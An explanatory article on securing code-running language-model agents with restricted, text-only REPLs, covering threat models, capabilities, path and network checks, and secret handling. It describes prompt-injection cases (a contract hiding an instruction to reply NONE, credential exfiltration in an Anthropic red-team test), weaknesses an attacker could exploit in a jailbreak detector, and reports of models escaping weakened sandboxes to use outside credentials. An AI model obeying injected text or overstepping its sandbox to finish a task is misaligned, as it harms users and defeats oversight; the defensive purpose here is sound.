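# Restricted REPLs for language-model agents: text-only whitelisted interfaces and what to block by default

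## Why agents are given a REPL, and what can go wrong

A language model by itself only produces text. To get work done with one, developers build an agent, a program that repeatedly lets the model act and shows it the result. Many agents act by writing code, which goes to a REPL (read-eval-print loop), an interpreter that runs one snippet at a time, shows the output and keeps the variables for the next snippet. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when L. Peter Deutsch and Edmund Berkeley wrote of a "read-eval-print cycle" in describing a version of the Lisp programming language.

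The machine that runs the REPL usually holds things that the agent's code should not access. That machine and the program that starts the REPL make up the host. A restricted REPL separates the agent's code from the host. The code can call only a short list of host functions, which the developer writes and the host runs, and only text passes between the code and the host. The code cannot use files, the network, imports or reflection (a program's ability to inspect and change its own objects, classes and running functions) unless the developer grants access.

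### One turn of the loop

*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the REPL cycle as four steps in which a user enters a statement, the environment evaluates it and updates the program state, the output appears, and the cycle repeats. In an agent, the language model enters the statements instead of a user.

A small example comes from Pydantic's *Monty*, the introduction to a Python interpreter that the software company Pydantic makes for running code from AI models. The question is how long the energy in a chocolate bar could power a light bulb. The host has put two names into the REPL: a function, `nutrition`, and a number, `bulb_watts`, whose value is 10. Slightly adapted, the model's snippet looks like this:

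```python
energy = nutrition("chocolate bar")["kcal"] * 4184   # joules
hours = energy / (bulb_watts * 3600)
print(round(hours, 1))
```

The interpreter starts on the first line and calls `nutrition`, which runs in the host. The host might consult a database or a website, but the REPL receives only the return value, here a small table with the entry 230 kcal. (A strictly text-only REPL would pass a string instead.) The interpreter then does the arithmetic and prints 26.7. The host copies the output into the model's conversation, and the model writes its answer or another snippet. Both variables stay in memory, so if the user then asks about a 60-watt bulb, the model can divide `energy` by a different number without looking anything up.

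The developer has to explain all this to the model. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions for one such agent, which state that the REPL persists across turns, list the functions the model may call, and warn that the host cuts off printed output after about 20,000 characters. The agent follows a design from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), in which a long prompt is stored in the REPL as a variable and code sends pieces of it to a model.

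A REPL lets an agent write code instead of making ordinary tool calls. In an ordinary call, the model names one function and its arguments, the host runs it, and the whole result goes into the conversation before the model picks the next function. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. With ordinary calls, the model makes 20 round trips and reads thousands of expense lines. With code, one script loops over the employees and prints only those who overspent, so the model reads a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes. Anthropic notes elsewhere that each ordinary call also requires a full pass through the model. Code can also pass one function's output directly to another or store it in a variable for later.

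The advantage of code disappears when the model has to think about each result before choosing the next call, since a script cannot skip that step. For many tasks, though, the case for code is strong enough that Pydantic calls it uncontroversial and says the controversy is over how to run the code.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out which parts of a system its designers trust and what they expect the other parts to attempt. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trust the compiler that checks the agent's code, the library that the code calls and the runtime that executes it. They do not trust the cloud-hosted model, any code it submits, or anything it reads from outside, such as web pages and tool outputs. Even a model that one has chosen and paid for can produce harmful code in several ways.

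The simplest thing that can go wrong is an honest mistake. For example, a model clearing out temporary files might build the folder's path from a variable that happens to be empty, and so delete the contents of some other folder. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking an agent's code before it runs, assumes that even a well-intentioned model is an unreliable programmer. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the security guide for the smolagents agent library, describes the risk from plain error as low, but also mentions cases in which a model tried to run dangerous code while attempting to help.

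Another risk is prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in a document or tool result as though it were an instruction. This can happen because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Zhao and colleagues distinguish direct injection, which comes in a hostile user's prompt, from indirect injection, which comes in a file, web page or tool result that the agent reads. Agents open to the public face direct injection constantly.

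When an agent has a REPL, text injected into its input can lead it to run malicious code. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes incomplete checks in smolagents on certain internal attributes of Python objects, which allowed code to escape the sandbox. The flaw has a severity score of 7.6, in the "high" band. According to the entry, an attacker needs prompt injection to get the agent to write the malicious code. The attacker therefore doesn't need direct access to the interpreter, and may only need to leave text where the agent will read it.

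Even with no attacker involved, a model can also overstep by working around a restriction to finish its task. AI companies disclosed several such incidents in 2026. Finally, someone may have tampered with the model before the developer obtained it, though Hugging Face considers this very unlikely with well-known models from reputable providers.

These causes call for somewhat different defences. A fairly crude barrier will catch most mistakes, but an attacker will try one route after another to get past it. Hermetic's *Threat Model* describes its sandbox, which runs inside an ordinary Python process, as "not a security boundary". The developers recommend it for models that behave badly without being malicious. Such a sandbox is reasonable for an agent that works only on its developer's own data. Once the agent reads web pages or strangers' email, however, even an honest model may start carrying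 out a hostile person's instructions without warning, so it is safer to assume that any snippet could be hostile. Zhao and colleagues accept that untrusted text will influence the model, and try only to limit what the resulting code can do.

The damage that code run in a REPL could do depends on what the host holds. Code can read, alter or delete files. Odersky and colleagues observe that coding agents often get access to an entire project folder, which may include confidential documents and credentials such as passwords and API keys (the secret strings with which a program identifies itself to an online service). A stolen credential extends the damage beyond the machine to whatever accounts it opens. Secrets can also leak from a REPL with no network access, because anything a snippet prints enters the conversation, and if another company runs the model, that company receives the text.

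The host's position on a network matters because a machine inside a company can often connect to internal services that block outside connections. Code can also use up the host's resources. An infinite loop or a very large memory request can stall everything else on the machine, and Hugging Face gives the example of code that uses a permitted image library to save thousands of pictures until the disk fills up.

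### Ambient authority and capabilities

All of these resources are within reach of an ordinary Python process. The following lines need no special privileges and exploit no flaw:

```python
import os
print(os.listdir(os.path.expanduser("~")))   # the user's home folder
print(sorted(os.environ))                    # names of environment variables
```

This code requested a home folder by name, and the operating system granted access because the process belongs to a user who may read that folder. For the same reason, the code could delete the user's files, open a network connection or start another program. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that code has merely by running, without having received it from anyone. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an essay on access control, states the general rule that "an application you run can do anything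 you can do".

The essay illustrates the danger with a story from the programmer Norm Hardy. A company that rented out time on its computers offered customers a FORTRAN compiler. The compiler recorded each job in a billing file, so it had permission to write there. A customer then gave the name of the billing file as the place to put the compiler's output. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the output overwrote the billing records. Hardy called this problem the confused deputy. The compiler acted for both the company and the customer, and it had no way to use the company's permission only for billing. An agent that holds its user's permissions while it reads a stranger's web page is in much the same position.

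The essay's remedy is the capability, which both names a resource and gives the right to use it. A file path is only a name that any program can make up, so the system has to decide separately whether to grant access. An open file handle both identifies the file and gives access to it. If a word processor started with no access and received a handle only to the document its user picked, it could damage only that document. Capabilities can also be narrow, with separate ones for reading a file and writing to it.

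In an object-capability system, where a reference to an object is itself the capability, Habitat Chronicles gives only three ways to obtain one:

- Creation: code that makes a new object receives a reference to it.
- Transfer: code that already holds a reference passes it to other code with which it can communicate.
- Endowment: an object's creator gives it certain references at the start.

These rules fit a restricted REPL well. The host endows the REPL with a namespace, the table of names that the code can refer to. The code can create strings, lists and small functions, but it can get anything else only by transfer, as the return value of a host function. A reviewer can therefore work out what the code could ever reach by reading the starting namespace and the host functions, without considering every snippet a model might write. This holds only if code cannot forge a reference and cannot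 extract references that another object keeps private. The second condition is hard to meet in ordinary Python, because reflection lets code look inside objects.

The usual guide to how much the host should put in the namespace is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. NCC Group, a security consultancy, applies the principle to smolagents. It recommends that generated Python handle logic, mathematics and text and call tools, and that all contact with databases, services or the internet go through tools that the developer has written with constraints.

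Capability researchers prefer the term "least authority" to "least privilege" because a program can have more permissions than the authority it gives its caller. On Unix, the command for changing a password has permission to rewrite the whole password file, but it lets the person who runs it change only their own entry. Similarly, a good host function may have broad permissions in the host but give the code that calls it the authority to do only one narrow thing.

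### What to list, and where to enforce it

A developer can restrict a REPL with a whitelist, which permits only what is listed, or a denylist, which blocks only what is listed. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, has a Python REPL with a denylist. It provides all of Python's built-in functions except seven, including those that open files, import modules and run strings as code. Python's functions for examining objects remain available because they are not on the list. The interpreter in smolagents uses a whitelist. Code can import a few modules, such as those for mathematics and dates, and any other import raises an error unless the developer has added the module. Any operation not defined in the interpreter also raises an error.

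When a whitelist omits something useful, a snippet stops with an error and somebody notices, whereas a denylist that omits something dangerous appears to work until an attack succeeds. This is a strong argument for blocking by default, but Hugging Face warns that an innocent-looking module on a whitelist can give access to a harmful one. Both kinds of list are also applied to each step separately, and Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it away in another.

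Whatever the list contains, some part of the system has to enforce it. There are four main places:

- The interface: the host chooses which functions and values the code receives.
- The interpreter: it carries out only those operations that its developers chose to implement.
- The type checker: a compiler examines the whole snippet and rejects it before any line runs.
- The operating system: containers, filters on system calls and virtual machines confine the entire process, whatever code is inside.

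Developers disagree about how far to trust the interpreter without help from the operating system. Hugging Face says no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and recommends running the code in a separate environment. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes Monty as a sandbox with no container, system-call filter or virtual machine, in which code cannot touch the host because the interpreter has no operation for doing so. These positions are closer than they sound because the interpreters differ. Hugging Face's smolagents interpreter is a Python program that handles real Python objects, with all their internals, whereas Monty is a new interpreter written in Rust that gives sandboxed code no way to call native code. Pydantic also runs Monty in a separate worker process by default, and pays people who report ways to escape the sandbox.

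## Passing only text across the boundary

Agents called recursive language models already pass almost nothing but text across the boundary between the agent's code and the host. Zhang and colleagues built them for a different purpose, which was to handle inputs too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

### The REPL of a recursive language model

From the outside, a recursive language model takes in a string and returns a string, like any other language model. Inside, a run goes like this:

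1. The host stores the whole input in the REPL as a string variable, `context`.
2. The host tells the root model, the one that will write the code, how long the input is and may show it the first few characters.
3. The root model replies with code, and the REPL runs it.
4. When the code calls `llm_query(prompt)`, the host sends that string to a language model and returns the reply as another string. This is a sub-model call.
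5. The host adds a shortened copy of whatever the code printed to the root model's conversation, and the root model writes more code.
6. The root model ends the run by writing its answer inside `FINAL(...)`, or by naming a variable that holds the answer in `FINAL_VAR(...)`.

Because sub-model calls happen inside ordinary code, a short loop can ask the same question about thousands of passages without the root model reading any of them. Zhang and colleagues tried this on questions about 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. The input was too long for GPT-5, but a recursive version of it answered 91.3% of the questions correctly. A coding agent that had the documents in a file scored slightly higher, at 94.0%. But on a task that required comparing pairs of entries in a long list, the same coding agent scored 4.8 out of 100, while the recursive model scored 58.0. In later work, *Language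 Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* trained a model in this kind of REPL on short tasks only, and found that it could then do similar tasks 2 to 64 times longer.

All this takes one string variable, one host function and `print`. The code doesn't need files or a network connection, so the design suits a restricted REPL well.

Returning the final answer has caused the most trouble. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes submitted a plan as the final answer, and in one set of training runs 16% of turns misused `FINAL`. In *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*, by the AI company Prime Intellect (2026), the code instead writes its answer into a variable and sets a second value to true when the answer is ready. DSPy's *RLM*, part of a library for building programs out of model calls, provides a `SUBMIT` function. With either method, the host doesn't have to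 search the model's prose for a marker. Searching the printed output would be even worse, because a document containing the marker could end the run as soon as the code printed it.

### How much output comes back

Published systems cut off printed output at quite different lengths. Compared with the limit of about 20,000 characters mentioned earlier, other systems allow less per turn, though the developer can change most of these limits:

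- 10,000 characters in DSPy and in OpenJarvis' *rlm_repl*, the REPL of an agent framework.
- 8,192 characters in Prime Intellect's version and in OpenEnv, a framework of environments for training agents.
- 4,000 characters in *recursive language model*, the documentation of a smaller project, which also limits each sub-model prompt to 10,000 characters.

The limit on printed output is mainly meant to keep the root model's conversation short. Prime Intellect notes that its limit forces the model to work through long inputs with code and sub-models, because it cannot simply print them. Such limits do little to keep a document confidential, because code can print it in pieces. Over DSPy's default of 20 turns, it could print 200,000 characters.

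A shortened output can also mislead the model, which may mistake the first part of a list for the whole list. OpenEnv's *python executor* therefore adds a note giving the full length of the output. When a snippet prints nothing, DSPy asks the model whether it forgot to print.

### Why a copied string is safer than a live object

A live object comes with its methods, its class and whatever those refer to. Suppose a developer wants an agent to read a contract and puts the host's own `contract` object into the namespace:

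```python
print(contract.text)           # what the developer meant to share
contract.database.delete_all() # what came along with it
```

The second line works because the object holds a reference to the database connection it came from, which has the host's permissions. Removing this attribute might not be enough, since Python code can also go from an object to its class and from there to other parts of the program. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines. The agent's code needs a host object to look up drug data, and an attacker could try to work back from that object into the host process. The REPL therefore gives the code only a proxy, a stand-in that intercepts its calls.

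A copied string has no connection to the database, so changing the copy doesn't affect the original. *SPEAR* (2026) uses this property in a system where one model improves the prompt given to another. The code receives the current prompt as a read-only string and can change the real one only by calling `set_prompt`. This makes changes easy to check, although the developers say their sandbox would not withstand a determined attacker.

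For full protection, the copy has to be in a separate process or in an interpreter that keeps its own objects apart from the host's. In an ordinary Python process, even a string shares its class with the host's strings, and the host functions are live objects too, so a REPL can look text-only without being so. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the introduction to the library maintained by Zhang and colleagues, explains that the code runs inside the host process by default, which it calls reasonable for low-risk local tasks but a problem where malicious users might be involved. *LocalREPL*, the documentation of that default, says that the code shares the host's memory and may call `open`, Python's function for opening files. In OpenJarvis, `llm_query` is annotated as taking and returning a string, but the namespace also contains live Python modules, and the final answer can be an object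 of any type. Python does not enforce such annotations when code runs, so the host has to check the types itself.

When code runs in a separate process, its calls have to cross the boundary as messages. *REPL Environments* describes two ways the library does this. In the local REPL, `llm_query` sends its prompt through a socket, a channel for passing data between programs, to a handler that calls the model. For a cloud sandbox, the host repeatedly checks for requests over HTTP. The socket adds little security in the local REPL because the code and the host still share memory.

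### JSON values, copied records and numbered handles

Passing only text can be awkward because code often needs numbers, lists or tables. The smallest way to relax the rule is to allow JSON, a text format for numbers, strings, true and false, lists, and sets of named values. JSON data has no methods and no references to anything in the host. The `nutrition` function in the chocolate-bar example returned this kind of value.

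JSON requires the host to check structure as well as length, because a list might be enormous or a field might hold the wrong type. In DSPy, for example, a developer can declare that a run must return an integer called `error_count` and a list of strings called `critical_errors`. If the submitted values don't match, the model receives an error message and can try again.

Functions cannot be sent as JSON, so for its isolated REPLs, the library of Zhang and colleagues accepts custom tools only as JSON values or as the source code of a function, which then runs inside the sandbox. A tool that needs a password would therefore need it inside the sandbox, where the agent's code might read it. A host function that receives a message from the sandbox can keep the password in the host.

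DSPy can copy a table from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, into the sandbox by converting it to bytes and rebuilding it there at the start of the run. The sandboxed code then has a real pandas table with all its methods, which come from the sandbox's own copy of pandas and give no access to the host.

Moving records from the REPL to the host is riskier, because the host has to rebuild something that untrusted code produced. Python's pickle format is especially dangerous, since loading a pickle can call functions named in it. Even turning an object into text can run code. OpenEnv's *python executor* converts a result to JSON where it can and otherwise calls Python's `repr`, which calls the object's `__repr__` method. Untrusted code may have defined that method, so it is safer to do the conversion on the REPL's side and send only the finished string.

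When an object cannot sensibly be copied, such as an open browser page or a very large dataset, the host can keep it and give the code a numbered handle. When the code passes back the number 7, the host looks up entry 7 in a table and acts on that object. Anyone can guess a small number, so a handle works as a capability only if each session has its own table, containing only objects the session may use. Unix treats open files the same way.

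*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses identifiers of this kind. A controller model directs other models, and the host stores each piece of work under a stable identifier. To finish, the controller has to choose a stored piece as the final answer instead of writing a new one. This restricts the last step more tightly than a free-text answer would, although the stored pieces are still text written by models.

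Handles also require the host to store what each number refers to. Prime Intellect considered a web-research tool, `click(index)`, that opened a numbered result from the previous search. It left the tool out because tracking earlier searches was difficult in its REPL and `open(url)` could do the same job. In a restricted REPL, however, `open` is riskier because it accepts any address, including one into which the code has written private data, while `click` can reach only pages that the search returned.

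### An agent questioning an untrusted contract

A company has received a supply contract of 600,000 characters from a seller, and asks an agent how it could end the contract and what that would cost. The seller wrote the text, so the host should treat all of it as untrusted. The host keeps the contract and gives the REPL four functions, along with `print`, `int` and ordinary string operations:

```python
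find_text(phrase: str) -> str    # positions of a phrase, separated by spaces
slice_text(span: str) -> str     # "48210:49710" returns those characters
ask_model(question: str, passage: str) -> str
submit(answer: str) -> None      # ends the session
```

Every argument is a string, including the positions, and so is every result that comes back. The root model starts with a search that ignores capital letters:

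```python
hits = find_text("terminat")
print(hits)
# prints: 3120 48210 131877 402655
```

It then has a sub-model read the text after each match:

```python
question = ("What notice must the buyer give to end the contract, and "
            "what must it pay? Reply NONE if the passage does not say.")
for hit in hits.split():
    end = int(hit) + 1500
    passage = slice_text(f"{hit}:{end}")
    print(hit, ask_model(question, passage))
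# prints: 3120 NONE
#         48210 90 days' written notice.
#         131877 NONE
#         402655 In the first two years, 15% of remaining orders.
```

Finally, it submits an answer with the positions that support it:

```python
submit("The buyer must give 90 days' written notice (48210). In the first "
       "two years it must also pay 15% of remaining orders (402655).")
```

The sub-model has read 6,000 characters, or 1% of the contract, and the root model has read only a few lines. The search could have missed a clause that used the word "cancel" instead, so a careful agent would search for several phrases.

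At every call, the host first checks that each argument is exactly a string. An object that merely behaves like one is not good enough, because in a shared process its methods might run the agent's code inside the host. The remaining checks depend on the function, and the limits here are only illustrative:

- `find_text` accepts up to 200 characters and searches for them literally. It doesn't accept regular expressions, a language for describing patterns, because some patterns can take an extremely long time to match. It returns at most 50 positions and says if there were more.
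- `slice_text` accepts two whole numbers that are in order, inside the contract and no more than 5,000 apart. It has no argument for a file name, so the code cannot point it at another document, as the customer did with the compiler's billing file.
- `ask_model` checks the length of both strings and counts the call towards a limit. (DSPy's default is 50 sub-model calls per run.) The host chooses the model, keeps the API key and gives the sub-model no tools.
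- `submit` accepts one answer of limited length and checks that the code has actually read the text at each position cited. The host then displays the answer as plain text, with the contract's own wording beside each claim.

The host could instead have put the whole contract into the REPL as a variable, as recursive language models do. The code could then search the contract more flexibly, but the host could no longer record or limit what the code read.

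### What a string can still do

These checks protect the host only while it treats the answer as text. If the host passes the answer to Python's `eval`, which runs a string as code, the agent can run code outside the REPL. The same can happen if the host pastes the answer into a database query or a command line. If the host uses the answer as the name of a file to open, the agent can choose which file the host opens. The usual remedy is to keep commands and data separate, for example by writing the database query in advance and supplying the answer only as a value to search for.

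The contract may also contain instructions. The seller could add a sentence next to the cancellation fee telling any AI model that reads it to reply NONE. If the sub-model obeys, the answer omits the fee, and every check in the host still passes because NONE is a valid reply. The sub-model could also repeat an injected instruction in its reply, which the root model would read before writing its next snippet. Its code could still use only the four functions, so the seller could not get at the company's files this way. However, the company might sign a contract on bad advice.

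Restricting what a reply can contain leaves less room for such instructions. The host could require the sub-model to return a number of days, or a quotation that appears word for word in the contract. A matching quotation shows that the contract contains those words, but the sub-model may still have left out another clause.

Information can also leak through the answer. Suppose the company also puts a memo stating the highest price it would pay into the REPL, and asks the agent to draft a reply to the seller. A hidden instruction in the contract could get the agent to include that price in the draft, which the company would then send to the seller. If the host displays answers as formatted text, an answer could also include an image whose web address contains part of the memo, and the reader's browser would send that text out when it tried to load the image. Displaying answers as plain text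 prevents the image leak, but the surest protection against the first leak is to keep the memo out of any session that reads the seller's text.

### RLM-JB, a detector that uses the same interface

One response to hidden instructions is to screen text before the agent reads it. Shavit (2026), in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, presents RLM-JB, a detector that does this with a recursive language model. A jailbreak is text designed to get a model to break its rules. RLM-JB examines the input one segment at a time:

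1. If the text looks like Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits, the detector decodes it.
2. It splits the text into paragraphs or, where that doesn't work, into pieces of 1,200 characters. Text shorter than 200 characters stays whole.
3. For each segment, code in the REPL builds a prompt and calls a worker model, which replies with a verdict, a confidence score, the types of attack it found and an explanation.
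4. A parser turns the reply into structured data.
5. If any segment is malicious, the detector labels the whole input malicious. A few fixed rules can then change the result.

Shavit tested the RLM-JB detector with each of three worker models on 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts. The attacks imitated AutoDAN, a method that automatically searches for jailbreaks that look like natural text. With GPT-5.2, RLM-JB caught 98% of the attacks and raised four false alarms. With GPT-4o, it caught 97% and raised one false alarm, and with DeepSeek-V3.2, it caught 92.5% and raised none.

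These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, and nobody designed attacks to beat RLM-JB, as Shavit acknowledges. Shavit also reports that GPT-5.2 alone caught only 59.57% of attacks, and credits the segment-by-segment procedure with the improvement. That comparison is hard to rely on because no whole number of attacks out of 400 gives 59.57%, so the baseline probably comes from a different set of cases. The baseline figures also conflict, since Shavit reports false alarms on 1.67% of harmless prompts but also reports that every alarm was correct. The procedure takes up to three times as long as the baseline.

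An attacker might be able to exploit several details of the design. In one version of RLM-JB, the root model writes the screening code after reading the beginning of the suspicious text, so instructions placed there might influence the code that is supposed to catch them. The formula for splitting paragraphs keeps only those above a minimum length, so the worker model would not screen a short malicious paragraph. One of the fixed rules changes a malicious verdict to safe if the text looks like reporting about an attack, so an attacker could try to make malicious text look like reporting.

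The parser also treats unreadable replies as safe. It tries to read the worker's reply as JSON, then as a Python dictionary. If both attempts fail, it labels the segment SAFE and attaches the explanation "Segment classified as SAFE." An attacker may therefore get a harmful segment through just by including text that makes the worker reply in the wrong format, and the record would look like an ordinary safe verdict. RLM-JB already has an ERROR verdict for whole inputs. If the parser used it for unreadable replies, and the host blocked the input until a retry succeeded, a garbled reply would cause a delay or a false alarm instead of letting an attack through.

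## Files, network, processes and secrets

The contract agent answered its question without opening a file, connecting to a network, starting a program or having a password. Other jobs need at least one of these. An agent that corrects invoices has to read them, and one that converts prices needs current exchange rates. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent should start with no outside access and get only the access its job requires.

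Another option is to ask the user to approve each access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that blocks the network by default and allows writing only inside the project folder, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

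### Files

Removing Python's `open` function does little by itself to block file access, because code has many other ways to reach files. The `os`, `pathlib` and `shutil` modules can read, rename or delete them, `sqlite3` can create database files, and many data libraries can load or save a table by file name. To block file access, a developer has to keep all of these out of the REPL or use an interpreter that has no file operations of its own. In Pydantic's Monty, code can reach files only through host functions or through folders that the host has attached.

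A manipulated snippet that can read files might search for private keys or customer records and print them. One that can write files may do lasting damage without deleting anything. For example, many agents reload a memory file at the start of each session, so they would also reload any injected instruction saved there.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, found 15 security issues in eight widely used coding agents. Some arose because file tools worked outside the project folder. By combining these issues, the researchers ran arbitrary commands on the user's machine in five of the agents and extracted data from anywhere on the machine in four. The agents had their default settings, and the user did not approve any of these actions.

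An agent without file access can still work on a document if the host supplies the text, either as a string or through a function like `slice_text` that can read only that document.

When an agent has to look through many files, the host can mount a folder so that it appears inside the REPL at a path the host chooses. For example, `/data` might lead to one year's invoices, with no path leading to any other files on the host. A read-only mount is enough for searching and summarising. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also has a mode that allows writing but not deleting. That would stop a careless clean-up, but code that can write to a file can often empty it, which is just as bad if there is no backup.

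Monty also offers a copy-on-write mount, which suits jobs that involve editing. Suppose an agent has to correct the dates on 300 invoices. The code reads the originals, but its changes go into a separate layer in memory. Later reads return the changed version, while the file on disk stays the same. At the end, the host can show a person the differences, save the changes that the person accepts and discard the rest. The layer needs a size limit, and it doesn't protect confidentiality, since the code can still read every original. If the host saves all the changes automatically, the mount provides little protection.

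Coding agents often have looser defaults. xAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to restricting the company's Grok agent, lists four sandbox profiles, all off by default. Three of them, including "read-only", allow reading anywhere on the disk. The built-in profiles also don't permanently protect `~/.ssh`, the folder where many people keep the private keys for their servers, so a user has to add it to a denylist.

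### Checking where a path leads

A host function that reads files from a folder has to check that each requested path stays inside it. The obvious check is whether the path begins with the folder's name, say `/work/project`. That check would accept all of these:

- `/work/project/../payroll/may.csv`, which leads to the payroll folder because `..` means "go up one level".
- `/work/project-old/notes.txt`, which is in a different folder whose name happens to start the same way.
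- `/work/project/latest`, which could be a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location. Nothing in the name shows where it leads.

The host therefore has to work out the real location first and compare it with the permitted folder afterwards. Anthropic gives the same warning about links in Cowork's mounted folders. In Python, the check can look like this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

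ROOT = Path("/work/project").resolve()

def read_file(name: str) -> str:
    path = (ROOT / name).resolve()       # follow links and ".." first
    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):    # then compare whole folder names
        raise PermissionError("outside the project folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

If the code passes a full path such as `/etc/hosts`, Python ignores `ROOT` when it joins the two, and the comparison on the next line catches the problem.

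If another program, or the agent itself, can write to the folder, it could still replace a file with a link between the function's check and its read. Linux can prevent this by opening the file and enforcing the folder limit in a single operation. The check also cannot detect a hard link, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and doesn't point to another path. For a few dozen documents, it is simpler to avoid paths altogether by having the host list the documents and the code select one by number.

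### Network

Python code can open network connections through standard library modules such as `socket`, `urllib.request`, `http.client` and `smtplib`, and many programs use the separate `requests` package. Some functions that read files can also use the network. For example, `pandas.read_csv` accepts a web address in place of a file name, so a developer who allows it for local tables might also allow downloads.

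With network access, faulty code might send test orders to a live shop or repeat a request thousands of times. Code manipulated by an attacker could send out private text or fetch further instructions. On many cloud machines, a request to a fixed internal address returns temporary credentials for the machine's account, so code could obtain a secret without reading any file.

A REPL that blocks network access should also block DNS lookups. Before a program connects to a named host, it normally asks a DNS server for the host's numerical address. The owner of a domain can see the names looked up under it, so code could send out a little data inside a name even if every later connection failed.

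A developer can also wrongly believe that the network is off. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and Anthropic said it believed the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents. The host can guard against this mistake by trying to connect from inside the REPL's process before each session and refusing to start if the attempt succeeds. This check would also reveal differences between platforms, as in xAI's two strictest profiles, where the network block on programs that the agent starts works on Linux but has no effect on macOS.

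The narrowest useful permission is a host function with one purpose. A function called `exchange_rate(currency)` could keep the web address in the host and accept only codes from a list of 32 currencies. A manipulated snippet could still pass information to the exchange-rate service through its choice of currency, but each call would send at most five bits, or roughly one letter. Leaking a long contract this way would take hundreds of thousands of calls. A general `fetch(url)` function could send a page of text to anyone in one call.

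Some agents need more access than this, for example to browse a large documentation site. The host can send all their traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests, and give it a list of permitted servers. The proxy has to compare the full hostname and check again after every redirect, because a permitted page can forward a request to a different server. Even when these checks work correctly, permitting a server lets the agent use everything that server offers, including uploads. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on such a list as a capability.

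### Other programs

Python code can start another program with `subprocess.run`, `os.system` and several other functions in `os`. Some packages also start programs in ways that aren't obvious, for instance to convert a video.

Code that can start another program can bypass every restriction inside the interpreter. Removed functions, blocked imports and path checks affect only the code that the interpreter runs. The operating system runs the new program directly, with the permissions of the user who owns the REPL's process. That program could be a second copy of Python, with `open` and every module available, and it may keep running after the REPL session ends. Only limits outside the interpreter still apply. xAI's sandbox, for example, uses operating-system features that cover both the agent's process and any programs it starts.

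Restricting the code to a whitelist of programs gives limited protection, because ordinary tools such as `find` and `git` can start other programs. A host function that runs one fixed command is better. For example, a coding agent might get `run_tests()`, which takes no arguments and returns the test results as text.

A `run_tests()` command can be unsafe if the agent can also edit the test files, because it will run whatever code the agent has written there, outside the restricted interpreter. The command therefore needs its own operating-system sandbox.

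Claude Code once had a similar problem with project settings. A settings file inside a project could name a command to run automatically, and Claude Code read the file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Someone who opened an attacker's project to review it would have run the attacker's command. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read the settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

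### Secrets

Programs commonly receive passwords and API keys as environment variables, which Python code can read with `os.environ` or `os.getenv`. Other secrets are stored in files, such as the AWS credentials file. Secrets can also enter a REPL less visibly, for example in a database object that keeps its password as an attribute, or in an error message that includes a URL containing a key.

Anthropic tested this danger on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude's safeguards look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have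 prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

A new process normally inherits all the environment variables of the program that started it, including any secrets they contain. A host that runs the REPL in a worker process therefore has to start the worker with an empty environment, or with only the few harmless variables that the interpreter needs. If a service requires a key, the host function adds it after the call has left the REPL, so the code that calls `exchange_rate("EUR")` never handles the key. The host should also remove the key from error messages before returning them. These steps protect the key only if the REPL runs in a separate process or interpreter.

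Sometimes a program inside the sandbox has to identify itself to a service directly. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's credentials outside it, in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a single-session token with fewer permissions, and Anthropic can cancel the token without affecting the user's login.

Neither method prevents code from misusing the access it has. If the host provides `send_email`, an agent that cannot read the email password can still send a damaging message. But it cannot pass the password to someone who could use it from another machine after the session ends.

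### Can the model be trusted to stay inside?

These precautions matter because models sometimes use files and credentials they are not supposed to use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's models did this in more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks had no solution inside it. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

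Two weeks later, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, described an Anthropic test with a similar design. Siren gives a model a routine task and places something helpful just outside a weakened sandbox. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, some prompts stressed urgency, but none gave the model permission to leave. The newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They clearly misused what they found in at most 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. (Siren defines misuse more narrowly, so these rates are not comparable with the 3.1% and 39%.)

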